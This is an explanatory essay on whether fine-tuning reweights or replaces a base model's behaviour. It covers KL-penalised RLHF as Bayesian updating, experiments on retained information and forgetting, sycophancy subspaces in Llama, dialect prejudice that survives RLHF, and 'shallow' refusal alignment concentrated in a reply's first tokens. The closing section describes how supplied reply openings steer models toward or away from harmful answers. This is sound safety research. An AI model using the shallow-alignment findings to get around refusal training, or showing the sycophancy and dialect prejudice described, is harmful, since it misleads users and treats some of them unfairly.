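# Do fine-tuned language models keep the behaviour of their pretrained base? The evidence

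## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the Bayesian formula that links them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one to be an AI assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, developers train it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

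How much fine-tuning changes a pretrained model is an open question. One theory treats fine-tuning as a Bayesian update, in which the pretrained model is the prior distribution over possible replies, the fine-tuning signal is the evidence, and the finished assistant is the posterior. If that is right, fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the pretrained behaviours without removing them, so a harmful reply that a developer has trained away would still have a low probability of appearing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out the exact mathematics at the core of this theory for one widely used kind of fine-tuning.

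### From text prediction to an assistant

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and pretraining raises the probability of the token that came next in the document. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes such a model as an estimate of the probability distribution over sequences of tokens, where the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. The base model is the network after pretraining and before any fine-tuning, viewed as this distribution.

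A base model is fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it makes a poor assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. A request for a cake recipe might produce a recipe, but it might equally produce a second request or the rest of a forum thread in which somebody complains about their oven, since all of these follow such requests somewhere on the web.

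Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good replies and continue next-token training on them. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the effect as mostly elicitation and formatting, with little new raw capability. The objective is maximum likelihood, which rewards the model for matching the examples and uses the base model only as the starting point.

In preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives one reason for using comparisons: some qualities, such as politeness or tone, are hard to define with a single correct reply. Developers can then fit a separate reward model that predicts these choices and train the language model to produce replies that it scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly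 on the pairs.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning and DPO, reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it writes itself. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from a reward model, and the procedure is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For reasoning and agent work, developers now often skip preference tuning and go straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

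### Log-odds and KL divergence

Log-odds help make the Bayesian claim precise. The log-odds of reply a against reply b is log(p(a)/p(b)), where p is the probability of a reply and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the replies are equally likely and about 1.95 if a is seven times as likely as b. Log-odds suit Bayesian reasoning because evidence that multiplies the odds by some factor adds that factor's logarithm to the log-odds.

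The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one whole distribution is from another. Write π₀ for the base model and π for the model in training. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. In words: sample texts from the model in training, ask each time how much more likely that model makes the text than the base model does, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A model that always produced one particular reply, to which the base model gave probability 0.10, would lie log 10, or about 2.30 nats, from the base model. A model that gave any probability at all to a text the base model ruled out entirely would lie infinitely far away.

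### The objective and its optimum

The standard recipe for RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This penalty is an anchor. With the base model as the reference, the objective is

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The positive number β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the base distribution. A larger β keeps the model closer to that distribution and gives reward less influence.

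The best possible π can be found without calculus, by a route that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces to one fact: KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only between identical distributions. Write out both terms of J and pull out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log[ π(x) / (π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ].

This looks like a KL divergence from π to the expression π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β). It is not quite one, because that expression does not sum to one over all texts. So let Z be its sum, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

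π∗(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π∗. So π∗ is the unique optimum, and maximising J means minimising the KL divergence KL(π‖π∗). Dymetman traces the same exponential form to control theory in the 2000s, and reports that researchers on language-model fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

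Compare Bayes' theorem, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The base model π₀ plays the prior. The factor exp(r(x)/β) plays the likelihood, and Z is the normalising constant. For any two replies a and b, Z cancels:

log(π∗(a)/π∗(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

After fine-tuning, the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds before fine-tuning plus a scaled difference in reward. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) derives the same identity for a model choosing among a finite set of actions. Because a change in log-odds corresponds to a difference in reward, a developer using DPO can fit the changes in log-odds directly to people's choices without building a reward model.

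Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as literal Bayesian inference by introducing a yes-or-no variable, "optimality". They let exp(r(x)) be the probability of a yes given text x, with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Conditioning the base model on a yes then gives π∗, once β is absorbed into the reward. However, nobody observes this variable, and developers define the evidence by choosing the reward. According to Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, KL-penalised training in general gives "posterior-like" distributions, which are literal posteriors only if the reference and the training signal belong to a single joint probability model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, uses the more cautious terms "generalized Bayes update" and "pseudo-likelihood".

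Commenters on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the 2022 paper, disagreed about whether staying near the original distribution is a principled goal. One called it a hack and argued that developers who want diverse outputs should put diversity into the reward. Another replied that feedback on hard questions may never be reliable, and that an update which really is a conditional of the original model guards against optimising bad feedback. Both can accept the Bayesian derivation, since they disagree only about the purpose of staying near the original distribution.

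### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and only three replies are possible. The base model gives probability 0.70 to a harmful answer, 0.20 to a blunt refusal and 0.10 to a polite refusal. Developers set the reward at 0 for the harmful answer and 1 for either refusal, with β = 0.2. A reward of 1 then multiplies a reply's weight by exp(5), about 148.4.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(r/β) | Posterior |
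|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| Blunt refusal | 0.20 | 1 | 29.68 | 0.656 |
| Courteous refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 14.84 | 0.328 |

The weights sum to Z = 45.22, and dividing each weight by Z gives the last column. The reply that was most likely in the base model now appears about once in 65 replies. The log-odds of the harmful answer against the blunt refusal fell by 5, from +1.25 to −3.75.

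Both refusals became more than three times as likely, but the blunt one is still twice as likely as the other, as it was in the base model, because the reward did not distinguish between them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that replies with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

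The optimum, which is the posterior in the table, scores higher than the obvious alternatives. The untouched base model has no penalty, but its expected reward is only 0.30, so J = 0.30. A model that always refused courteously would get the full reward of 1, but it would be 2.30 nats from the base model, and the penalty of 0.46 would reduce J to 0.54. Always refusing bluntly is a smaller departure from the base model and gives J = 0.68. The posterior is 1.11 nats away and gives J = 0.76. It keeps a small chance of the harmful answer because removing that chance entirely would increase the penalty more than the reward.

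### What the prior rules out, and what the reward cannot

The formula multiplies π₀(x) by an exponential, which is never zero. So for any finite reward, however high or low, π∗(x) is zero exactly when π₀(x) is zero. Halving β to 0.1 in the example cuts the harmful answer to about one reply in 9,400. Smaller values of β make it rarer still, but no positive β removes it.

Probabilities of exactly zero hardly arise in practice, because standard language models give every sequence of tokens some positive probability (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). In practice, the first consequence applies to replies so improbable that the model never produces them during training. As *What Broke & Why* puts it, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A reply with a base probability of one in a trillion would need an enormous reward advantage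 to matter, and it would have to be sampled during training before it could be scored.

Developers who want some text to have exactly zero probability need a different kind of evidence, with a likelihood of 1 for acceptable text and 0 for the rest. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The zero likelihood corresponds to a reward of minus infinity, and the acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities. A filter that discards bad replies and draws again samples exactly from this distribution. But Dymetman shows that the KL divergence from any ordinary language model to the filtered distribution is infinite, because the model always gives some probability to forbidden text. The divergence in that direction is therefore useless as a training target.

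A Bayesian update can still change a model's behaviour sharply, because differences in reward affect the odds exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss values of β as low as 0.001, at which a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by exp(1000). At that strength, the prior has almost no effect on whether the model refuses, but it still determines how the model refuses wherever the reward is the same. Treating fine-tuning as reweighting therefore gives the firmest predictions about features of a reply that don't affect its reward.

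### Why training only approximates the posterior

π∗ exists on paper. A real training run searches for network weights that come close to it, and Korbak and colleagues identify this search with variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a posterior by the nearest member of a manageable family. The family may not contain the posterior, and the search may not find even the nearest member.

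Dymetman's *Binary Rewards* paper shows how far a trained model can end up from the posterior, using a case small enough to compute exactly. The texts are the 27 three-token sequences that a three-token vocabulary allows, and the nine whose first and last tokens match earn a reward of 1. Each token the model generates can depend only on the one before, so the model cannot represent the match between first and last. At β = 0.1 the exact posterior spreads over all nine matching sequences, but the trained model put 97% of its probability on one. Models with the same restriction could have come much closer to the posterior, but optimising the objective did not lead to them. Even when Dymetman removed the restriction, gradient descent collapsed at small β.

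Training code often implements the anchor, the KL penalty, incorrectly. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible replies, so the code estimates it token by token from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four common ways of doing this and found that only one gives the correct gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) on average. With another, the penalty's expected gradient is zero, so on average it does not anchor the model. The popular algorithm GRPO uses a version that is also biased and does not optimise the intended objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports similar errors in a number of open-source projects, and some developers omit the penalty altogether.

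The reference model is not always the pretrained base. Shah and colleagues anchored each run to the model it started from, and one of their two main models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned, so the prior in its runs was the instruction-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning has no such anchor, so the formula alone does not relate the result to the base model.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not yet explain why, in RLHF experiments at the AI company Anthropic, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

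So the 2:1 odds are preserved at the optimum, but we have to measure a given assistant to know whether it has them. If the odds have shifted, the algebra is still correct, but that assistant's distribution is not the posterior.

### Outputs and what lies behind them

The formula assigns probabilities to texts and has no term for weights or internal mechanisms. Two networks with quite different internals can have the same output distribution, so a perfect match to π∗ would not show whether fine-tuning kept the mechanism behind the harmful answer or rebuilt it to give the right probabilities.

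The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Developers average the objective over the prompts in their training set, but in the formula, the reward for refusing one dangerous request implies nothing about how the model will respond to a different kind of request. Real models do generalise between prompts, and the formula doesn't explain how. One proposal applies Bayes' rule to personas, the characters a model learned to simulate from its pretraining text, and treats each rewarded reply as evidence about which character is speaking. This adds a hypothesis about what the base model contains, which could be false even if the formula's derivation is correct.

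## Reweighting and replacement: definitions and direct tests

The claim that fine-tuning keeps the base model's behaviour can refer to the model's outputs, the mechanisms that produce them, or the information the network stores. A fine-tuned model might keep one of these and lose another, so reweighting and replacement need separate definitions for each.

For outputs, reweighting means that the fine-tuned distribution is the base distribution multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two replies with the same reward then keep the relative odds they had in the base model. If those odds change, the result is at least partly replacement, because something besides the base model and the reward has shaped it, such as the style of the example answers or an accident of optimisation.

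Inside the network, a behaviour such as flattering the user depends on particular neurons and on patterns of activity across them (activations). Reweighting keeps this mechanism but changes how often the model enters the states that produce flattery, or how strongly those states affect the next word. Replacement means that fine-tuning removes the mechanism or builds a different one.

If fine-tuning only reweights stored information, an observer could still read from the activations what the base model had computed about a text, even if the fine-tuned model no longer uses it. Replacement destroys that information.

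### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that can happen to information that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a base model detects whether a user writes British or American English and matches the user's spelling. Developers then fine-tune it to give correct answers, with the same reward for either spelling.

If fine-tuning erases the information about whether a user is British or American, the activations no longer differ between the two groups. If it reroutes the information, the activations still differ, but the model writes "color" to everybody. If it rescales the information, the model still matches the user's spelling, but the information takes up a smaller share of the network's activity.

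Li and colleagues measure storage, use and space separately. They test storage by training a linear probe, a simple predictor, to recover the information from the activations. They test use by changing the information while holding fixed everything that affects the reward, and recording how much the model's choice changes. They measure space as the share of variance in the activations that the information accounts for.

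A signal's share of variance can shrink without any information being lost. Shrinking a signal inside a network and amplifying it again where later layers read it leaves the network computing exactly the same function. When Li and colleagues did this to a trained network, the signal's share of variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, but the probe's accuracy and the effect on the model's choices stayed the same.

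Behaviour alone is also weak evidence of which change occurred. If the British spellings disappear, the cause could be erasure, rerouting, or plain reweighting with a small β and a reward that slightly favours American spelling. If a little more training then brings them back, the model may have kept the information, or the distinction may be so easy that the model learned it again from scratch. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network, or at least comparing it with one that never had the information.

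### What the anchor protects

The KL-regularised optimum gives a definite prediction for cases like the spelling example. When two replies earn the same reward, the reward term (r(a) − r(b))/β in the previous section's log-odds formula is zero, so the base model's log-odds between them stay the same. Li and colleagues extend this to pairs of prompts. If every reply earns the same reward on one prompt as on the other, as might happen with the same question in British and in American English, the reward term is identical for both prompts, and any difference between the base model's log-odds on the two prompts survives in full. A model that reaches this optimum must therefore still use the information behind that difference, which it can rescale but not erase or reroute.

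Supervised fine-tuning does not protect this information. Where several answers are equally good, whoever writes the examples picks one, and the best fit to those examples does not depend on the base model's preferences. Reinforcement learning without an anchor doesn't protect the information either, because every policy that earns the maximum reward is equally good, however it divides its probability among the replies that earn it.

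### A test in worlds with a known answer

To check these predictions, Li and colleagues needed to know exactly what information the base model held. They used hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each hidden state combined a three-class task variable and a nuisance variable. The team pretrained small four-layer transformers to predict the symbols until their loss was within 0.0005 nats of the best possible.

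In fine-tuning, the model picked a symbol at certain points and earned a reward if the symbol belonged to the right class. Each class had two symbols, and the choice between them never affected the reward. The pretrained model's preference between the two depended on what it had inferred about the nuisance variable.

With an anchor, the trained networks behaved as the algebra predicts. The team plotted each fine-tuned model's log-odds between the two symbols against the base model's, so a slope of 1 means perfect preservation. For β of 0.04 or more, the slopes ranged from 0.93 to 1.02 across three training methods, including DPO and GRPO. Ordinary training can evidently get close to the posterior in some settings, though it did not in Dymetman's small example.

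After supervised fine-tuning, a probe could still recover the part of the information that bears on the next symbol almost as well as before (0.98 of the base model's level), but the model's choice responded to the nuisance variable only 0.15 times as strongly. The model could have learned the task without this change, since an anchored run with β = 1 earned practically the same reward (0.691 against 0.693) and its choices responded to the nuisance variable as strongly as the base model's.

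Without an anchor, the small transformers settled on one symbol per class and produced it regardless of the history, though the information again stayed decodable. The team repeated these runs with eight random seeds for each pretrained model. In 17 of 18 combinations of model, class and training method, all eight seeds settled on the same symbol, so the pretrained network had largely fixed the outcome. But that symbol was the one the base model preferred on average in only five of nine cases. The fine-tuned models had inherited something from the pretrained weights that could not be seen in the pretrained output distribution.

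None of these runs erased the information, so the team added strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and trained for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000. Under supervised fine-tuning, the part of the nuisance information that matters only for later symbols fell to 0.69 of its original level after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. An anchored model with the same weight decay kept 0.64 of that part, and nearly all of the part that affects the next symbol. At least in these worlds, then, information isn't erased just because the reward doesn't depend on it. Erasure took prolonged weight decay, and it affected only information that no part of the training objective depended on.

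The same experiments show that relearning speed can be a very poor test of whether a network still stores information. The team froze each network and counted the steps a new linear layer needed to learn a task that depends on the nuisance variable. The layer needed 154 to 244 steps on the base model and 233 to 432 after anchored training. After supervised fine-tuning, it failed to learn the task within 2,000 steps, even though a probe could still find the information, because the signal had become too faint for ordinary training to pick up quickly. Fast relearning doesn't prove that a network had stored the information either, because a network with no pretraining learned the task in 429 steps when the team trained all its weights.

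Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment in two real language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The models read a stream of letters from one of the hidden Markov worlds, and GRPO rewarded only the class of the next letter. With β of at least 0.3, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters drifted from the base model's values and returned within 1,000 steps. With β = 0.04, the log-odds overshot six- to ninefold and took several thousand steps to return in the one run that the team continued.

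Without an anchor, the preferences grew ten- to twentyfold in log-odds. A mild preference of 3 to 2 would become between 58 to 1 and 3,300 to 1. The language models therefore exaggerated the base model's preferences, whereas the small transformers dropped them. Li and colleagues had predicted exaggeration in both, and they leave open why pretrained language models exaggerate them.

These tasks are artificial and involve a single decision at a time, and nobody has measured how large the effects are when developers train on natural tasks. The team also examined three released pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Post-training changed the probes' peak accuracy on the belief state by at most 0.05, although activity in the later layers had concentrated into fewer directions.

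### Internal geometry in Llama

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, examine the question about mechanisms in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They study two naturally occurring failures: repetition, where the model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user believes.

For each failure, they identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts it, then found the few directions in which that activity mostly varies. These directions span a subspace, which the paper calls a chart. To check that these subspaces affect behaviour, they strengthened the activity in the one for repetition, and every model they tested repeated itself more.

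Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to show more or less of each failure and compared the subspace before and after. Their overlap score is 1 for identical subspaces and close to 0 for perpendicular ones. Over the four runs with each method, the overlap with the base model averaged 0.939 after DPO (an average rotation of about 8 degrees) and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning (about 25 degrees). Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not move the subspace back. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward optimisation mostly reweights it.

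The result fits the prediction that supervised training preserves less of the base model's behaviour, but the evidence is limited. The study tracked only two behaviours. It also used DPO to represent reward training in general, although DPO, unlike reinforcement learning, does not train on the model's own replies. DPO's objective also includes a reference model, which may be why it changed the model less.

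DPO also seems to have changed the behaviour much less. Wang and colleagues report two behaviour scores for each run. Supervised fine-tuning ended at 0.886 and 0.646 when it trained towards more sycophancy, and at 0.442 and 0.330 when it trained towards less. DPO ended at 0.370 and 0.474 towards more, and at 0.342 and 0.436 towards less, so training in opposite directions produced models with nearly the same scores. When a method barely changes a behaviour, there is little reason to expect it to change the mechanism behind it. A fair comparison would match the two methods on behavioural change, as Li and colleagues matched theirs on reward.

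A 25-degree rotation may also be too small to call a "rewrite". After supervised fine-tuning, the base model's subspace still separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic states, or repetitive from normal ones, 81% to 97% as well as the new model's own subspace did. In the small transformers of Li and colleagues, anchored training rotated the relevant directions by 20 to 77 degrees, but the models still stored and used the information. A probe fitted to the base model no longer worked, but a newly fitted one did. So a moved subspace shows that training has changed how the model encodes something, which is a weaker finding than replacement.

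### Training without an anchor

The formula's guarantees hold only when β is positive, and many developers now set it to zero. According to Li and colleagues, most current recipes for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards omit the KL penalty, whereas earlier ones used coefficients such as 0.04 and 0.001. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names two popular algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, that drop the penalty so that models can learn more freely. In the small transformers, GRPO stopped preserving the base model's preferences once β fell below a threshold between 0.003 and 0.02, which suggests that a very weak penalty can be no more effective than none.

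The Bayesian account could still be roughly right for these recipes if reinforcement learning stays near its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that it does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on the same new tasks using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. As scores on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept their old abilities almost intact, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

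Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning replies that the model writes during training. These replies already have reasonable probability, so training shifts weight among things the model does anyway, whereas supervised examples can come from anywhere. To isolate the cause, the team compared four methods on a science task. Models trained with the two on-policy methods forgot little, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers, and models trained with the two fixed-data methods forgot more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to on-policy data rather than the KL term, and finds that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the developer regenerates the examples from the current model at every epoch.

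Forgetting also increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods in a toy problem with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, the team could also work out which correct labelling was closest to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm.

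Their theorem is the strongest version of the claim. With a reward of 0 or 1, and under certain conditions on the family of models, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always earn the reward. That policy is the starting model with its failures filtered out, so equally good replies would keep their relative odds even without an anchor. In the example from the previous section, the harmful answer would vanish, and the blunt refusal would still be twice as likely as the polite one.

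Li and colleagues dispute this, because none of their unanchored models ended at that policy. The claim can fail under ordinary gradient steps. The proof in *RL's Razor* idealises training as repeated rounds of discarding failures and refitting the model to what remains, whereas a gradient step raises each reply's logit (the score a model converts into a probability) in proportion to the reply's current probability times its advantage over the average reward. In the worked example, both refusals have an advantage of 0.7. The blunt one has probability 0.20, so its logit rises by 0.14, while the polite one has probability 0.10 and rises by 0.07. That moves the odds between them past 2 to 1, although both earn the same reward, and each further step widens the gap. A real network also shares its weights across prompts, so a preference can spread from one history to all the others.

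The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured average performance and overall distance, and overall distance is not very sensitive to the odds between equally good replies. In the worked example, the closest policy that always refuses is 1.20 nats from the base model. A policy that always refuses bluntly is 1.61 nats away, only 0.41 nats further, even though it never refuses politely. So reinforcement learning may well stay closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does and still fail to preserve the base model's proportions. The Bayesian account predicts that those proportions will be preserved.

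These language-model experiments also started from an instruction-tuned model rather than a pretrained base, so they show only that further training can preserve the model it began with.

More recent experiments also limit how far the forgetting result extends. When Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence, the models trained with standard reinforcement learning forgot the earlier tasks badly. Adding the usual KL penalty did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn. They argue that this is because developers compute the penalty on the current task's prompts, whereas forgetting is a change in behaviour on other prompts. They prove that the divergence measured on an old task bounds the loss of performance on that task. Divergence on the new task is a fair proxy only if the two tasks are similar, and such similarity may explain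 why it worked so well for Shenfeld and colleagues.

Forgetting can even occur on a single fixed dataset. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful answers from runs of GRPO without a KL penalty and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. With Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the model trained on the original order solved 51.9% of test problems in at least one of 64 attempts, compared with 59.4% for the model trained on the shuffled order. The data were the same, so the difference came from their order. During reinforcement learning itself, forgetting can be permanent, because the reward cannot reinforce a correct solution that the model no longer produces. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced forgetting.

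An anchor does not guarantee variety either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes this to the anchored objective itself, since with a small β even a perfectly trained model may give nearly the same answer every time. It proposes raising the reward of good replies that are unlikely under the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term opposes.

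A narrow range of outputs is therefore weak evidence for or against reweighting. A model that always gives the same answer may be an exact posterior with a small β, or it may be an unanchored model that has settled on one of several equally good replies for reasons unrelated to the reward. Only the odds among replies with equal rewards distinguish the two cases, and few studies of deployed models measure those odds.

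### Base behaviour that fine-tuning loses

Two studies from 2026 document behaviour that becomes harder to find after fine-tuning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions where cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. As expected, the models then gave that side's answer by default, including on topics that training had not covered. The team calls this default collapse.

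The models also became worse at arguing the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to, though at the start they could argue either side. This ability declined faster with weaker regularisation towards the starting model, in both DPO and RLHF, as one would expect if regularisation protects behaviour the reward doesn't cover. But the prompt-by-prompt formula does not predict the decline. Training never rewarded a model for ignoring an instruction to argue the other side, and prompts with that instruction were not in the training set. The effect spread to them from the neutral questions.

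In most of the failures, the model could no longer pick out which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, it could identify the answer but refused to give it. Two further findings suggest that the ability was not erased, and rerouting would explain both. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, at least until later in training. Fine-tuning only on questions of the form "which answer expresses this view?" also restored much of the lost ability, while leaving the default mostly unchanged. This second finding is not conclusive, because the questions could have taught the distinction afresh and the team did not probe the activations.

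Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, studied a much broader kind of behaviour. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability each model assigned to those responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-tuned models has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

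Binz and colleagues found that the single most likely answer from post-trained models matches people's choices less often than before post-training. If the models did worse only because they were more certain and left less room for human variety, that match would not have changed. Post-training must therefore also change which answer is most likely, and reweighting can do this. The effect was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning, and a reward for correct reasoning lowers the odds of the mistakes people typically make. The study compares only probabilities, so it cannot show whether the post-trained models still contain a usable model of human error. Fine-tuning does not always cause this loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from human experiments, predicted people better on tasks outside its training set.

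### A prejudice that training left in place

If fine-tuning mostly reweights, a disposition that the training signal never touches should remain unchanged. The best-known natural case is dialect prejudice. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

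When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them with words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". But when it was given only text in the dialect, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often.

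Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. The openly stated stereotypes were more positive in GPT-3.5, but the ones triggered by dialect had not changed. Reweighting would produce this pattern if raters judged what models wrote about race and seldom saw the dialect associations. However, this account of the raters is an inference, and a comparison between two commercial models cannot rule out other differences in their training.

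The reward may not have been neutral either. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often prefer the standard version. Training with such a reward would tend to maintain or even strengthen the prejudice, so its survival would be weaker evidence of what fine-tuning does to dispositions it doesn't target.

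Newer work has also found this association. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in several varieties of English and measured the probability of adjectives describing a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked African American English with more negative adjectives than standard English, and Nigerian Pidgin with even more negative ones. The ten include both base and instruction-tuned models, so the prejudice is present before and after fine-tuning. Comparing each base model with its own fine-tuned version, adjective by adjective, would show whether fine-tuning changed the log-odds.

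## Why refusal training concentrates in the first words of a reply

Meta's 2023 assistant Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and argued that the model's safety depends mostly on such openings. They called the pattern shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply and leaves later probabilities close to the base model's.

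The Bayesian formula doesn't by itself explain why refusal training concentrates in the first words of a reply, because the exact posterior would usually change later words too. The concentration is therefore weaker evidence for reweighting than it first appears, although a small change at the start does leave most of the base model's behaviour in place.

### Measuring divergence token by token

The KL divergence between two models splits into a sum over token positions. Write y₍<t₎ for the tokens before position t. For a given prompt,

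KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|y₍<t₎) ‖ π₀(·|y₍<t₎) ) ],

where E averages over the openings y₍<t₎ that π itself writes. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token only, which a computer can calculate exactly.

Qi and colleagues used the same next-token divergence but measured it along harmful answers that they supplied. They generated answers to 330 harmful requests with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards, then fed each answer to a base model and to the assistant built from it. At every position they compared what the two models would write next. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the assistant's predictions were close to the base model's.

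Qi and colleagues describe this as the assistant spending most of its KL "budget" on the first tokens, which is a little misleading. The KL penalty is averaged over replies that the assistant writes, and it almost never writes these harmful answers, so changing its predictions in them would have added almost nothing to the penalty. Their measurement shows where behaviour changed, which need not be where the penalty was high.

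### Refusal as a pretrained pattern

If training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token close to zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if every later probability stays the same. The model must then write something else, and a base model can finish a refusal when given its opening words.

Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first words of the reply and letting the base models continue. GPT-4 judged whether each result was harmful.

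| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the corresponding assistants gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. The five-word opening therefore made the base models roughly as safe as the assistants. These base models had no safety training, so they must have learned from pretraining text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on to decline. Fine-tuning only has to make the opening likely, which reweighting can do.

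However, an assistant has to choose between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The experiment did not test whether the base model can do this, because the researchers made the choice for it by supplying the opening of the reply. The result also doesn't show whether Llama-2-7B-Chat finishes its refusals with the same internal mechanism as its base.

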